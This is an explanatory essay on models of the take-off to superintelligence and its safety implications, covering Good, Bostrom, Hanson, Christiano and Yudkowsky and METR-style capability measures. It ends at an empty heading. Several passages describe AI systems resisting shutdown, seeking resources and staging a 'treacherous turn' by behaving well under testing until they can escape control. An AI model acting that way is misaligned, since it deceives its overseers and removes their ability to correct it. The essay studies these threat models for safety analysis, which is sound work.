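# Models of the transition to superintelligence and what they say about safe development

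## What a model of the transition has to explain

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. Nobody has built one. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined it as a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower threshold, meaning an AI that does roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Authors differ on the threshold, partly because they have no agreed measure of intelligence. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reports a common feeling that AGI requires about human performance on most of the capabilities that researchers test, though some disagree.

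The take-off is the period in which AI goes from about human level to superintelligence. Some authors think it could last days, others decades. The literature on the question has grown since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Many researchers expect that a superintelligence with other aims would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve those aims while off. Sceptics reply that a machine has no built-in desire to survive. If the first group is right, a failure of alignment could be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or another catastrophe that humanity could not reverse.

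### Machines that design machines

The argument behind most of this work is six decades old. The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many later authors date to 1965, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
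3. Its successor can design a better one again, and the process repeats until human intelligence is far behind.

The original only implies the repetition in the last step, as Ord points out, but the argument depends on it. Later writers used the term "recursive self-improvement" for the loop in which AI helps develop more capable AI, which then contributes more. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and most authors use the phrase for any very rapid growth in AI capability that comes from the loop. A few define it more strictly, including Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who use it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* only when capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

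Good also expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The missed date barely weakens his argument, which is about what happens once such a machine exists. A bigger problem is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It might not, because even if a machine can design machines better than its makers can, each improvement may be harder to make than the last.

Chalmers pointed out that the argument for an intelligence explosion needs a "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that a 10% gain in intelligence in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would be more intelligent than its designer, but none would be more than about 21% above the starting point. The thesis could also fail because intelligence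 has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers.

There is evidence that research gets harder over time. David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy catches go first. Chip makers kept doubling transistor counts at a roughly steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept pace only by adding labour and capital. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

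That seems right, but it does not settle the matter, because the loop also adds research effort as AI improves. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they outpace that growth in effort, and economists try to capture the balance between the two in one number, the returns to research. Chalmers also notes that the proportionality thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to get from human level to superintelligence.

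### Three shapes of growth

Better researchers speed up progress and harder problems slow it down, which can lead to three outcomes. These outcomes are easiest to tell apart by how long each successive doubling of capability takes. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year, and the last column gives the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain.

| Successive doubling times, in months | What a doubling of capability does to the amount gained per month | Time for ten doublings |
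|---|---|---|
| 12, 24, 48, … | Leaves it unchanged | 1,023 years |
| 12, 12, 12, … | Doubles it | 10 years |
| 12, 6, 3, … | Quadruples it | Just under 2 years |

In the top row, each new system is a better researcher, but the remaining problems have become harder to the same degree, so capability rises by the same amount every month. That amount is a shrinking percentage of the total. Cunningham and colleagues call this slowing growth "fizzling out", which is a little misleading, since capability never stops rising. In the middle row, a system that is twice as capable adds twice as much each month, so growth is exponential. In the bottom row, a system that is twice as capable adds more than twice as much. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration if it happens with no growth in human researchers or chips.

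Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed a mechanism for the bottom row in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of research work, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Chalmers distinguishes this "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion, since thinking faster is not the same as thinking better, but the two explosions could reinforce each other.

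If each interval is half as long as the one before, the intervals add up to a finite total. The total is four years for Solomonoff's sequence and two for the one in the table, at which point the formula gives infinite capability. Bostrom's 2014 growth equation also reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. Supporters of such models claim only that the curve might fit for a while, over a large range of capability, before some limit applies.

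It is hard to know whether a curve that fits now will keep fitting. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projection he cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Steady exponential growth could come from a feedback loop just strong enough to keep the growth rate constant, or from a weaker loop plus more money and people every year, as in the chip industry. A trend line alone can't show which, so a model of the transition has to identify what produces the growth.

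### Measuring progress

Two measures of AI progress recur in these debates. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability.

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success against human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, or that it can do anything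 a person does in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. People also can't hand over every task below the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more (METR 2026).

The research organisation Epoch AI calculates the ECI from 41 benchmarks. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, it can work out which tests are harder and give more credit for doing well on those. The resulting score is harder to interpret than a time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the ECI, unlike the time horizon, is not tied to a measure outside the tests such as human working time. Epoch AI itself describes an ECI value on its own as an abstract number.

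The choice of measure affects the apparent shape of growth. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizon much better than a straight line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, found a linear rise in capability over time. These findings do not conflict, because they use different measures. Chalmers had warned that rescaling a measure of intelligence, for instance by taking logarithms, can hide an explosion. It is therefore safer to ask whether progress has sped up relative to a measure's own past trend than whether it "is exponential".

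Both measures also rely on tasks with checkable answers. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented newer METR evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and described the capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand summary of press coverage, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. One of them asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. If AI improves fast at coding but slowly at choosing what to research, the loop may run only as fast as people can make those choices.

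### Why speed bears on safety

METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its time-horizon evaluation on a new model. That delay matters little if capability doubles once a year. But if the first doubling takes 12 months and each one after it takes half as long as the last, the sixth takes about eleven days. A model could then be half as capable as the newest one by the time its evaluation is finished.

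Developers also learn from mistakes, as long as they make them while systems are still weak enough for people to recover. Ord worries that self-improvement would make the jumps between releases larger, so developers would lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI. He adds that a single misaligned system that helps build its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them.

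Coordination between companies or governments is also slow, even when everyone is willing. Acceleration could make them less willing, because it turns a small lead into a large one. If two developers are on the same path, three months apart, steady yearly doublings keep the leader about 19% ahead. On the accelerating schedule, the leader is twice as capable as its rival by month 21, and the gap is still widening. A developer that expects this has a reason to skip the tests that a fast take-off makes more urgent.

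Fast progress could also help safety, if AI systems speed up alignment research as much as everything else. Ord thinks it more likely that the processes that create risk would speed up more than those that reduce it, because reducing risk also takes deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand and respond. The outcome depends largely on how much safety work AI systems can do without people.

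Moving slowly also carries risks. Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His optimism was conditional on the machine being docile enough, a condition that quotations often leave out but Gizmodo reprints. He argued for both speed and care, but said little about how to trade one against the other.

### Four questions for any framework

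The frameworks that followed differ in their mathematics, and some have none. They become comparable when each has to answer the same four questions:

1. **What drives the speed of change?** It might be better algorithms that AI itself discovers, or more chips and money, or the rate at which institutions take up new technology.
2. **How many actors matter?** A model with one runaway developer gives different advice from a model with two hostile states or thousands of competing firms.
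3. **How hard is safe development?** Some authors put a probability on disaster, while others ask how quickly more time and research would reduce it.
4. **When will superintelligence arrive, or when should it?**

The last question combines two questions, what will happen and what somebody should do. A forecast addresses the first, and later events can show it to be wrong. A decision model addresses the second, taking forecasts as inputs and adding a standard for judging outcomes. Two people could agree that launching a superintelligence carries a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and still disagree about launching it. More data about AI would not settle their disagreement if they differed over whose lives to count. One might count only people alive today, many of whom will die of diseases that a superintelligence could perhaps cure, while the other might count every generation that would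 never be born.

In practice the two kinds of model are hard to keep apart, because what people decide changes what happens. Chalmers separates the question of whether an explosion will occur from how to handle one, but he qualifies every premise of his forecast with the words "absent defeaters". The defeaters he lists include disasters, a lack of inclination to build the machines, and active prevention. His forecast therefore holds only if nobody deliberately stops the process.

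## Bostrom's 2014 model of rapid self-improvement and a single winner

Good's argument stops at a machine far more intelligent than people. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, went on to ask how fast a machine would get there, who would control it and what it would do. The book ranges widely, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) complains that Bostrom often leaves his conclusions unstated. The central argument runs roughly like this:

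1. At some point an AI reaches about human level, including at the work of improving AI.
2. Money and talent then pour in, while the system is still fairly easy to improve.
3. The system becomes the main source of its own improvement, and goes on to superintelligence within minutes to years.
4. That is probably too fast for rivals to catch up, so the leading project gains enough power to dominate the world.
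5. High intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so the system won't have good aims unless its builders give it good aims.
6. Almost any final goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off.
7. A system with bad aims has reason to behave well while it is weak, so good behaviour in tests proves little.
8. Its builders must therefore solve the problem of control before the take-off, and their solution has to work the first time.

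Most of the dispute has been about the speed of take-off. A slow take-off would give other projects time to catch up and developers time to correct mistakes, even if Bostrom were right about goals.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's model of the take-off is one equation:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so when it is high, a given effort produces little gain. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, that the equation is true by definition. It becomes a claim about the world only when someone specifies how the two terms change over time.

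The effort to improve the system comes partly from outside, as researchers and money, and partly from the system itself. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes the total as *αI + β*, where *I* is the system's intelligence, *β* is the outside effort and *α* is how much effort the system contributes per unit of intelligence. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. In Benthall's notation, that happens when *αI* overtakes *β*.

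Three simple cases show the difference this makes. In each, the system starts with an intelligence of 1 and a rate of improvement that would double its intelligence in a year if the rate stayed constant.

| What changes as the system improves | Rate of change | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: outside effort and recalcitrance stay fixed | 1 | 12 months | 9 years | 999 years |
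| Effort rises in proportion to intelligence | *I* | 8.3 months | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Effort rises in proportion, and recalcitrance falls in proportion | *I*² | 6 months | 10.8 months | Just under 12 months |

Long before the crossover, the system contributes almost nothing to its own development, so effort is roughly fixed and growth is roughly linear. Well after the crossover, effort grows with the system's intelligence, so growth becomes exponential even if the system stays equally hard to improve. If doubling the system's intelligence also halves the difficulty of improving it, growth is faster than exponential, and the formula gives infinite intelligence at 12 months.

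One of Bostrom's illustrations reaches infinity at 18 months, but he did not believe this would happen. He cautioned that the assumptions would fail near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes this caveat in reply to a critical review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The reply comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

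The times in the table also depend on the starting rate, which the shape of the curve does not determine. I set it at one doubling a year only for convenience.

 An exponential with a doubling time of fifty years would be a slow take-off.

### Why Bostrom expected a short take-off

Bostrom called a take-off slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. A slow take-off would give governments time to pass laws and researchers time to try several approaches to safety. In a fast one, the outcome would depend on preparations already in place, because nobody would have time to do anything new. He thought a slow take-off was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

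He reasons that effort would rise, first because a human-level system would attract investment and then because of the crossover. He also reasons that recalcitrance might be low at that moment because of unused reserves. If the first human-level program ran on modest hardware, its owners could buy far more of it. If the program could read as well as a person but much faster, it could quickly absorb the whole internet. Bostrom calls these reserves a hardware overhang and a content overhang.

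Bostrom also argued that a single missing insight might hold AI below human level until everything else was ready, so that the system would leap far ahead once somebody found it. He thought that people overestimate the range of human ability. The gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks enormous to us, but it might be small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, in which case an AI could pass through the human range quickly. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) objects that a short distance gives us no information about how long it takes to cross. That is a little too strong, since distance and time should be at least loosely related, but the analogy can't show whether crossing would take days or decades.

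Grace's objection to the overhangs is more damaging. She asks why a system that reads extremely fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers use whatever helps, so they would probably have used up both overhangs by then. Even if they hadn't, each overhang provides only a one-time gain, which cannot sustain growth.

One reply in the same discussion is that weaker systems might be unable to use the reserves at all because they cannot really read. This leaves unexplained why the ability to read would arrive so suddenly. Another reply is that a human-level system could earn or steal the money for more hardware. That would matter much more to a small team than to a project that already has a government's budget.

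Grace's point about content has since held for large language models, which improved in large part by training on vast quantities of human text while they were still far below human level at most work. The hardware argument still applies in a different form. Developers do not leave chips idle, but training a model takes so much computing power that the same chips can afterwards run a great many copies of it. The first AI able to replace a researcher could therefore do the work of many researchers as soon as it is trained.

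A one-off gain could also be enough if it carried the system past the crossover. The argument then depends on whether growth continues after the easy gains run out.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Many tools help people make better tools without causing an explosion. Grace gives the example of Google improving its search engine so that people find things 10% faster. If Google's own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a difference to notice. Feedback becomes powerful only when a product does most of the work of improving itself, and Grace thinks Bostrom gives too little reason to expect that soon after human level. Bostrom does not say how much effort would have to grow, or where that crossover lies.

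She also checked whether more effort reliably brings faster progress by looking at renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980. The technologies' rate of improvement changed surprisingly little. This is weak evidence, because she looked at only one field, chosen for convenience, and public money was only part of the effort. Researchers have since tried to directly measure the returns to AI software research.

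Benthall accepts that the system might do nearly all the work, and asks what happens if it also becomes harder to improve. He makes recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence:

*rate of change in intelligence = (αI + β) / (γI + δ)*

As *I* grows, the constants *β* and *δ* stop mattering and the rate approaches *α/γ*, so growth becomes linear despite the self-improvement. Benthall says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, but Bostrom did expect diminishing returns to set in eventually on several paths to superintelligence. Still, Benthall's equation shows how much Bostrom's conclusion depends on when diminishing returns set in.

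In one intermediate case, recalcitrance rises only with the square root of intelligence. Growth is then faster than linear, but each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before. Whether that counts as an explosion depends on how long the first doubling takes and how many more doublings the system needs.

Benthall then tries to show that recalcitrance would rise by examining prediction, which almost any intelligent system needs to do. A system could predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. He argues that accuracy cannot improve beyond perfect calculation and that hardware limits speed. A system has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without learning from data, and it has to interact with the world to get data. He concludes that a system cannot undergo an intelligence explosion by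 rewriting its own algorithms alone, and that policy should focus on access to data and storage.

But a ceiling might be very far above human ability. Benthall does not estimate how far, and he concedes that his analysis is not decisive. Bostrom's case for a fast take-off also included a system buying hardware and reading human text, so he did not imagine it cut off from the world. Benthall's analysis is more useful for identifying what might slow a self-improving system.

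Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, had set out the possibilities a year before Bostrom's book. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron releases *k* further neutrons on average. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows. He describes three scenarios for AI:

- **Fizzle.** Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, so even millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one.
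- **Combustion.** AI gradually speeds up a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and no single system matters much.
- **Explosion.** An AI reinvests its gains in its own design and leaves human rates of progress far behind.

Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion with evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that gains in intelligence do not become exponentially harder. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also concerns natural selection, and engineers may face different obstacles. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought that AI might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, though he called this no more than an informed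 guess.

The reactor comparison also separates the strength of the feedback from its speed. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because it depended on a small share of neutrons that came out late. With the same *k* and no need for the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that improves by rewriting its software is like this faster reaction, while one that needs a new chip factory for each round of improvement is more like the Chicago reactor.

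Many objections to a fast take-off rest on the claim that AI progress depends on slow steps. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* lists physical experiments, factories, supplies of raw materials and legal permits, none of which faster thinking speeds up. MIRI replies that an AI thinking a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, but accepts that building a particle accelerator might hold it up. The objection is strong against the idea that an AI could invent and mass-produce new technology within days. It is weaker against an AI improving its own software, although training and testing new systems also takes time.

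### One project against the rest of the world

A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish a week-long take-off before the rival began, but the two would go through a ten-year take-off almost together. Bostrom thought the first case likely enough to plan for, and that it could give the leader a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. "Singleton" is his term for an actor that uses such a lead to become the world's single highest decision-maker.

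The economist Robin Hanson has disputed this since before Bostrom's book. He and Yudkowsky debated it in 2008 on a blog they shared, and the debate was later published as a book. Hanson has predicted that AI could make the world economy double every month to every year, but he doubts that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could outgrow everyone else combined when they are also trying as hard as they can to innovate.

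His reason is that "there's no one place to improve" intelligence. In a response to Bostrom's book, which Brundage quotes, Hanson describes intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules. On this view, a project that wanted to be much better at everything would need thousands of separate improvements. It could buy many of them from others, but its competitors could buy them too. Keeping its own improvements secret would mean losing the income from selling them.

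Yudkowsky answers that past innovators could not reinvest in their own minds. People used the gains from farming, science and computing to build many things, but not to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so the history of human economies may be a poor guide to AI growth. This is a good reason to expect AI to speed up growth, but it does not explain why only one project would have such an AI. Yudkowsky's argument for a single winner also requires the first system with self-sustaining returns to improve itself before anyone else can build or copy one.

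One estimate in the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the next of Grace's guides, is that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano notes that even this gain would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A reader replies that the project would not have to outproduce everyone, because it could steal, or gain control of a few crucial things such as armies. Christiano thinks it more likely that armed states would seize the assets of a dominant firm. But he agrees with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising jump in capability could give one project a decisive advantage.

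Grace adds that before the crossover, most of the system's improvement by definition comes from outside, which suggests that the outside world is improving at a similar pace. A project that pulled far ahead would have to do so mostly after the crossover, or by keeping something important to itself.

The development of language models partly supports both Bostrom and Hanson. Hanson's view that progress comes from thousands of separate improvements now looks less plausible, because one broad training method has improved coding, translation and mathematics together. But several companies learned to use that method, and they needed enormous sums of money, which is closer to the economy Hanson describes than to a small team with a secret method. Nobody has yet tested Bostrom's stronger claim about what happens after the crossover.

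### Goals and the first attempt

The second half of Bostrom's argument concerns what a superintelligence would do with its power. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A system as intelligent as Einstein could have counting blades of grass as its only goal. The thesis is about what is possible and does not by itself imply that dangerous goals are likely.

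The danger comes from combining the orthogonality thesis with the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that systems with very different final goals would still have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A system built to count blades of grass would count more reliably if nobody could switch it off or give it other work. It might also find uses for resources that people need to live, even if it didn't hate anyone.

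*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom reaches these conclusions only by changing what he means by intelligence. To argue for a take-off, he treats it as a single quantity that can grow. To argue that an AI's goals are independent of its intelligence, he treats it as skill at prediction and planning. To argue that the AI could manipulate people, do science and write software, he needs it to mean something close to the full range of human abilities, which includes reflecting on whether one's goals are worthwhile. According to the critique, a system with all those abilities would be very unlikely to keep a goal as absurd as filling the universe with paperclips.

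The first part of this objection is easier to answer than the second. MIRI points out that Bostrom used a single number for simplicity, and that he could instead make the argument by tracking programming ability and the other skills that improve with it. Those skills might improve unevenly, which would make it harder to say when a system reaches "human level". GPT-5's mixed record on tasks of the same length suggests that there may be no such moment. But a system with uneven skills can still be dangerous if it is strong at AI research and its weaknesses don't matter for gaining power.

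It is harder to say whether reflection would correct bad goals. Davis had made a similar argument: a machine that manipulates people must understand human morality, so making it follow morality should not be difficult. MIRI replies that a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. This is plausible, since there are plenty of clever people with terrible aims. But it does not show that training will give a machine terrible aims. Bostrom bases that conclusion on how hard it is to specify good ones.

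Bostrom argues that testing may not reveal that a developer got a system's goals wrong, because of what he calls the *treacherous turn*. Suppose a weak system has aims its developers would reject, and understands that they would retrain it or shut it down if they knew. Cooperating serves those aims best for as long as the developers can stop it. Once they can't, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. Until then, the developers would see the same long record of good behaviour from a dangerous system as from a safe one. The argument applies only to systems that can plan ahead and recognise their situation, but any superintelligence worth worrying about could do both.

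Bostrom therefore doubted that developers could rely on physical isolation, restricted abilities or alarms. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a map of his reasoning, explains that a superintelligence would probably find ways to act on the world that its guards had not thought of. Developers would have to shape the system's goals before it became powerful. Bostrom writes in his book's preface that it looks like "we will only get one chance," because a superintelligence with bad goals would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences.

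Bostrom does not estimate the probability of failure. His argument does not require safe development to be extremely difficult in itself, because even a moderately difficult problem is dangerous if nobody can learn from the first serious mistake. A more gradual take-off would weaken this part of the argument, since developers might see milder forms of the same failure first. But they could correct the failures they saw and still miss a system that had learned to hide them.

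One of Bostrom's concerns was that a machine would carry out an instruction literally, with disastrous results. His colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI told to keep people safe and happy that entombs them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Present language models, trained on human data, usually understand what such an instruction means, and their developers did not have to write out human values in code. An innocent misunderstanding is therefore less likely than it seemed in 2014. But a model may not act on what it understands, or may behave well only for strategic reasons. Understanding people well would, if anything, help it tell what its testers want to see.

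Bostrom thought it "somewhat likely" that superintelligence would arrive this century, and his argument does not depend on an early date. He advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protective ones come first, and solving the control problem before anyone needs the solution. He also recognised that people who count only the interests of those now alive have more reason to hurry, and he returned to this conflict in his 2026 paper on when to launch.

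## Continuous take-off and the spread of capability across many systems

Christiano agrees with Bostrom that a sudden jump in capability could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, but he thinks such a jump is unlikely. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that AI will already have transformed the economy by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, so the leading project would face rivals with systems almost as good as its own. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander's summary of the later debate, reports that Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast take-off.

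### Doubling the world economy

Bostrom defined the speed of a take-off by the calendar. Christiano uses world output instead. On his definition, take-off is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also quotes his matching prediction that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. Each doubling time corresponds to a steady rate of growth:

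| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present rate) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A four-year doubling requires growth nearly seven times as fast as today's, so this take-off is slow only compared with a jump from ordinary growth to 100% a year. Output could grow by 12%, 16%, 22% and 27% in successive years, double in the fifth, and still meet the definition. Bostrom would have called that a moderate take-off. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* points out that a "slow take-off" can be fast. "Continuous" is a clearer name, because Christiano claims that progress will not skip the intermediate stages.

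World output is an awkward measure of danger. Yudkowsky, who argued with Christiano about the essay in 2021, expects the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. If he is right, the definition would register a fast take-off only when it was too late to respond. Regulation could also hide progress in AI. Yudkowsky thinks most of the economy would reject weaker systems, just as planning laws would stop robots from building houses even if they could. Christiano replies that factories, solar panels, mining equipment and computer chips face fewer such barriers, and that growth would start there.

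### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano's main argument starts from the premises that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version and is usually almost as useful. If both premises hold for AI, somebody will build and sell the worse version first.

Economic and military incentives strengthen the argument. Christiano reasons that if a project could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody else could have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collected six months of enormous profits. A rival could also have used a somewhat weaker system, bought earlier, to seize the leader's assets before the leader became unbeatable.

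He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that people will have an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone has one that is very good at it. In his illustration, AI output doubles once a year while people do the research. When AI takes over the work, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. So he accepts that an intelligence explosion may happen, but expects it to begin at about the speed human researchers had already reached.

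Christiano thinks the history of technology mostly supports his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Yudkowsky thinks there are many exceptions, because a nearly complete design can still have almost no effect. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was close to that point but did almost nothing useful. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

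That is a good objection to the second premise, but Christiano replies that inventions that start small tend to become industries before they become important. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a sudden success, but aeroplanes had to improve a great deal before they changed the world, and by then many firms were building them. AI could be an exception if a new system could quickly copy itself or improve its own software, since neither would require years of building factories.

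### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano considers human evolution the best argument for a jump. Humans became far more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years of the two lineages separating, which is very fast compared with earlier evolution. Chimpanzees have most of what makes up a human brain, but they have made no progress towards anything like a space programme.

Christiano answers that evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, and the ability to do science was a side effect. Such side effects can appear suddenly, because selection was not steadily improving them beforehand. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

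Yudkowsky accepts the difference but thinks the human case still shows that a small change to a mind can sometimes make it much more general. Natural selection turned something like a chimpanzee into a human with relatively few genetic changes, and humans could eventually do nuclear physics as well as chip flint. Developers might find a similar change, whatever they are trying to optimise.

AI developers also don't optimise for usefulness alone. They train language models largely to predict text, and many of the models' skills are by-products of that training. This weakens Christiano's reply, though it is still a reason not to treat chimpanzees as a model of early AI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined the reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast take-off.

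Part of the disagreement is about biology. Christiano guesses that the main difference between humans and chimpanzees is brain size, or more precisely the number of neurons, and points out that brains were already growing unusually quickly in primates and birds. Yudkowsky asks why large dinosaurs didn't become intelligent much earlier if size was what mattered, since a bigger brain would have used a smaller share of their energy. He thinks that better "algorithms" in the hominid brain made extra size worth having. He concedes that if evolution had simply enlarged the same kind of brain, with predictable returns, intelligence would be less dangerous than he believes.

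### What would count as evidence

During the 2021 exchange, the researcher Ajeya Cotra helped Christiano and Yudkowsky find a more precise point of disagreement. They considered how long each new AI would take to improve itself explosively without human help. Both agreed that a system able to do this in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. Christiano expected the time to fall gradually, perhaps halving each year. At that rate, the fall from two years to two hours would take about 13 years, so a two-year explosion would end long before a two-hour one became possible. Yudkowsky expected a threshold, like the one in his reactor comparison, below which a system would never take off and just above which it would take off quickly.

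This disagreement was hard to turn into bets. Christiano predicted that coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex would earn a little at first and then grow steadily in value. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two. His confident predictions were about what happens after the threshold, though he said that 10% annual growth in world output, clearly caused by AI, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky should not get credit for predicting past surprises if his view permits almost anything before the end.

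One of those surprises came in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players years earlier than many people had expected. Christiano himself estimated that its successor, AlphaZero, was roughly ten years ahead of the earlier trend. But individuals and small teams had built the earlier Go programs, and he expects jumps when a large laboratory enters a neglected field, not in a field that already attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive invention could come from a neglected part of a crowded field.

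Christiano and Yudkowsky found one concrete disagreement, over whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave it a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano wrote that a gold might raise his probability of a fast take-off from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would raise them less if the AI won without solving the hardest problems.

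Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. The result therefore depended a good deal on which problems happened to be chosen. Christiano had warned beforehand that it would reveal little about whether progress is continuous, because developers had invested little in proving theorems. The bet is better evidence that he underestimated how fast AI would improve than that he was wrong to expect continuous progress.

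### A steady index and jumping benchmarks

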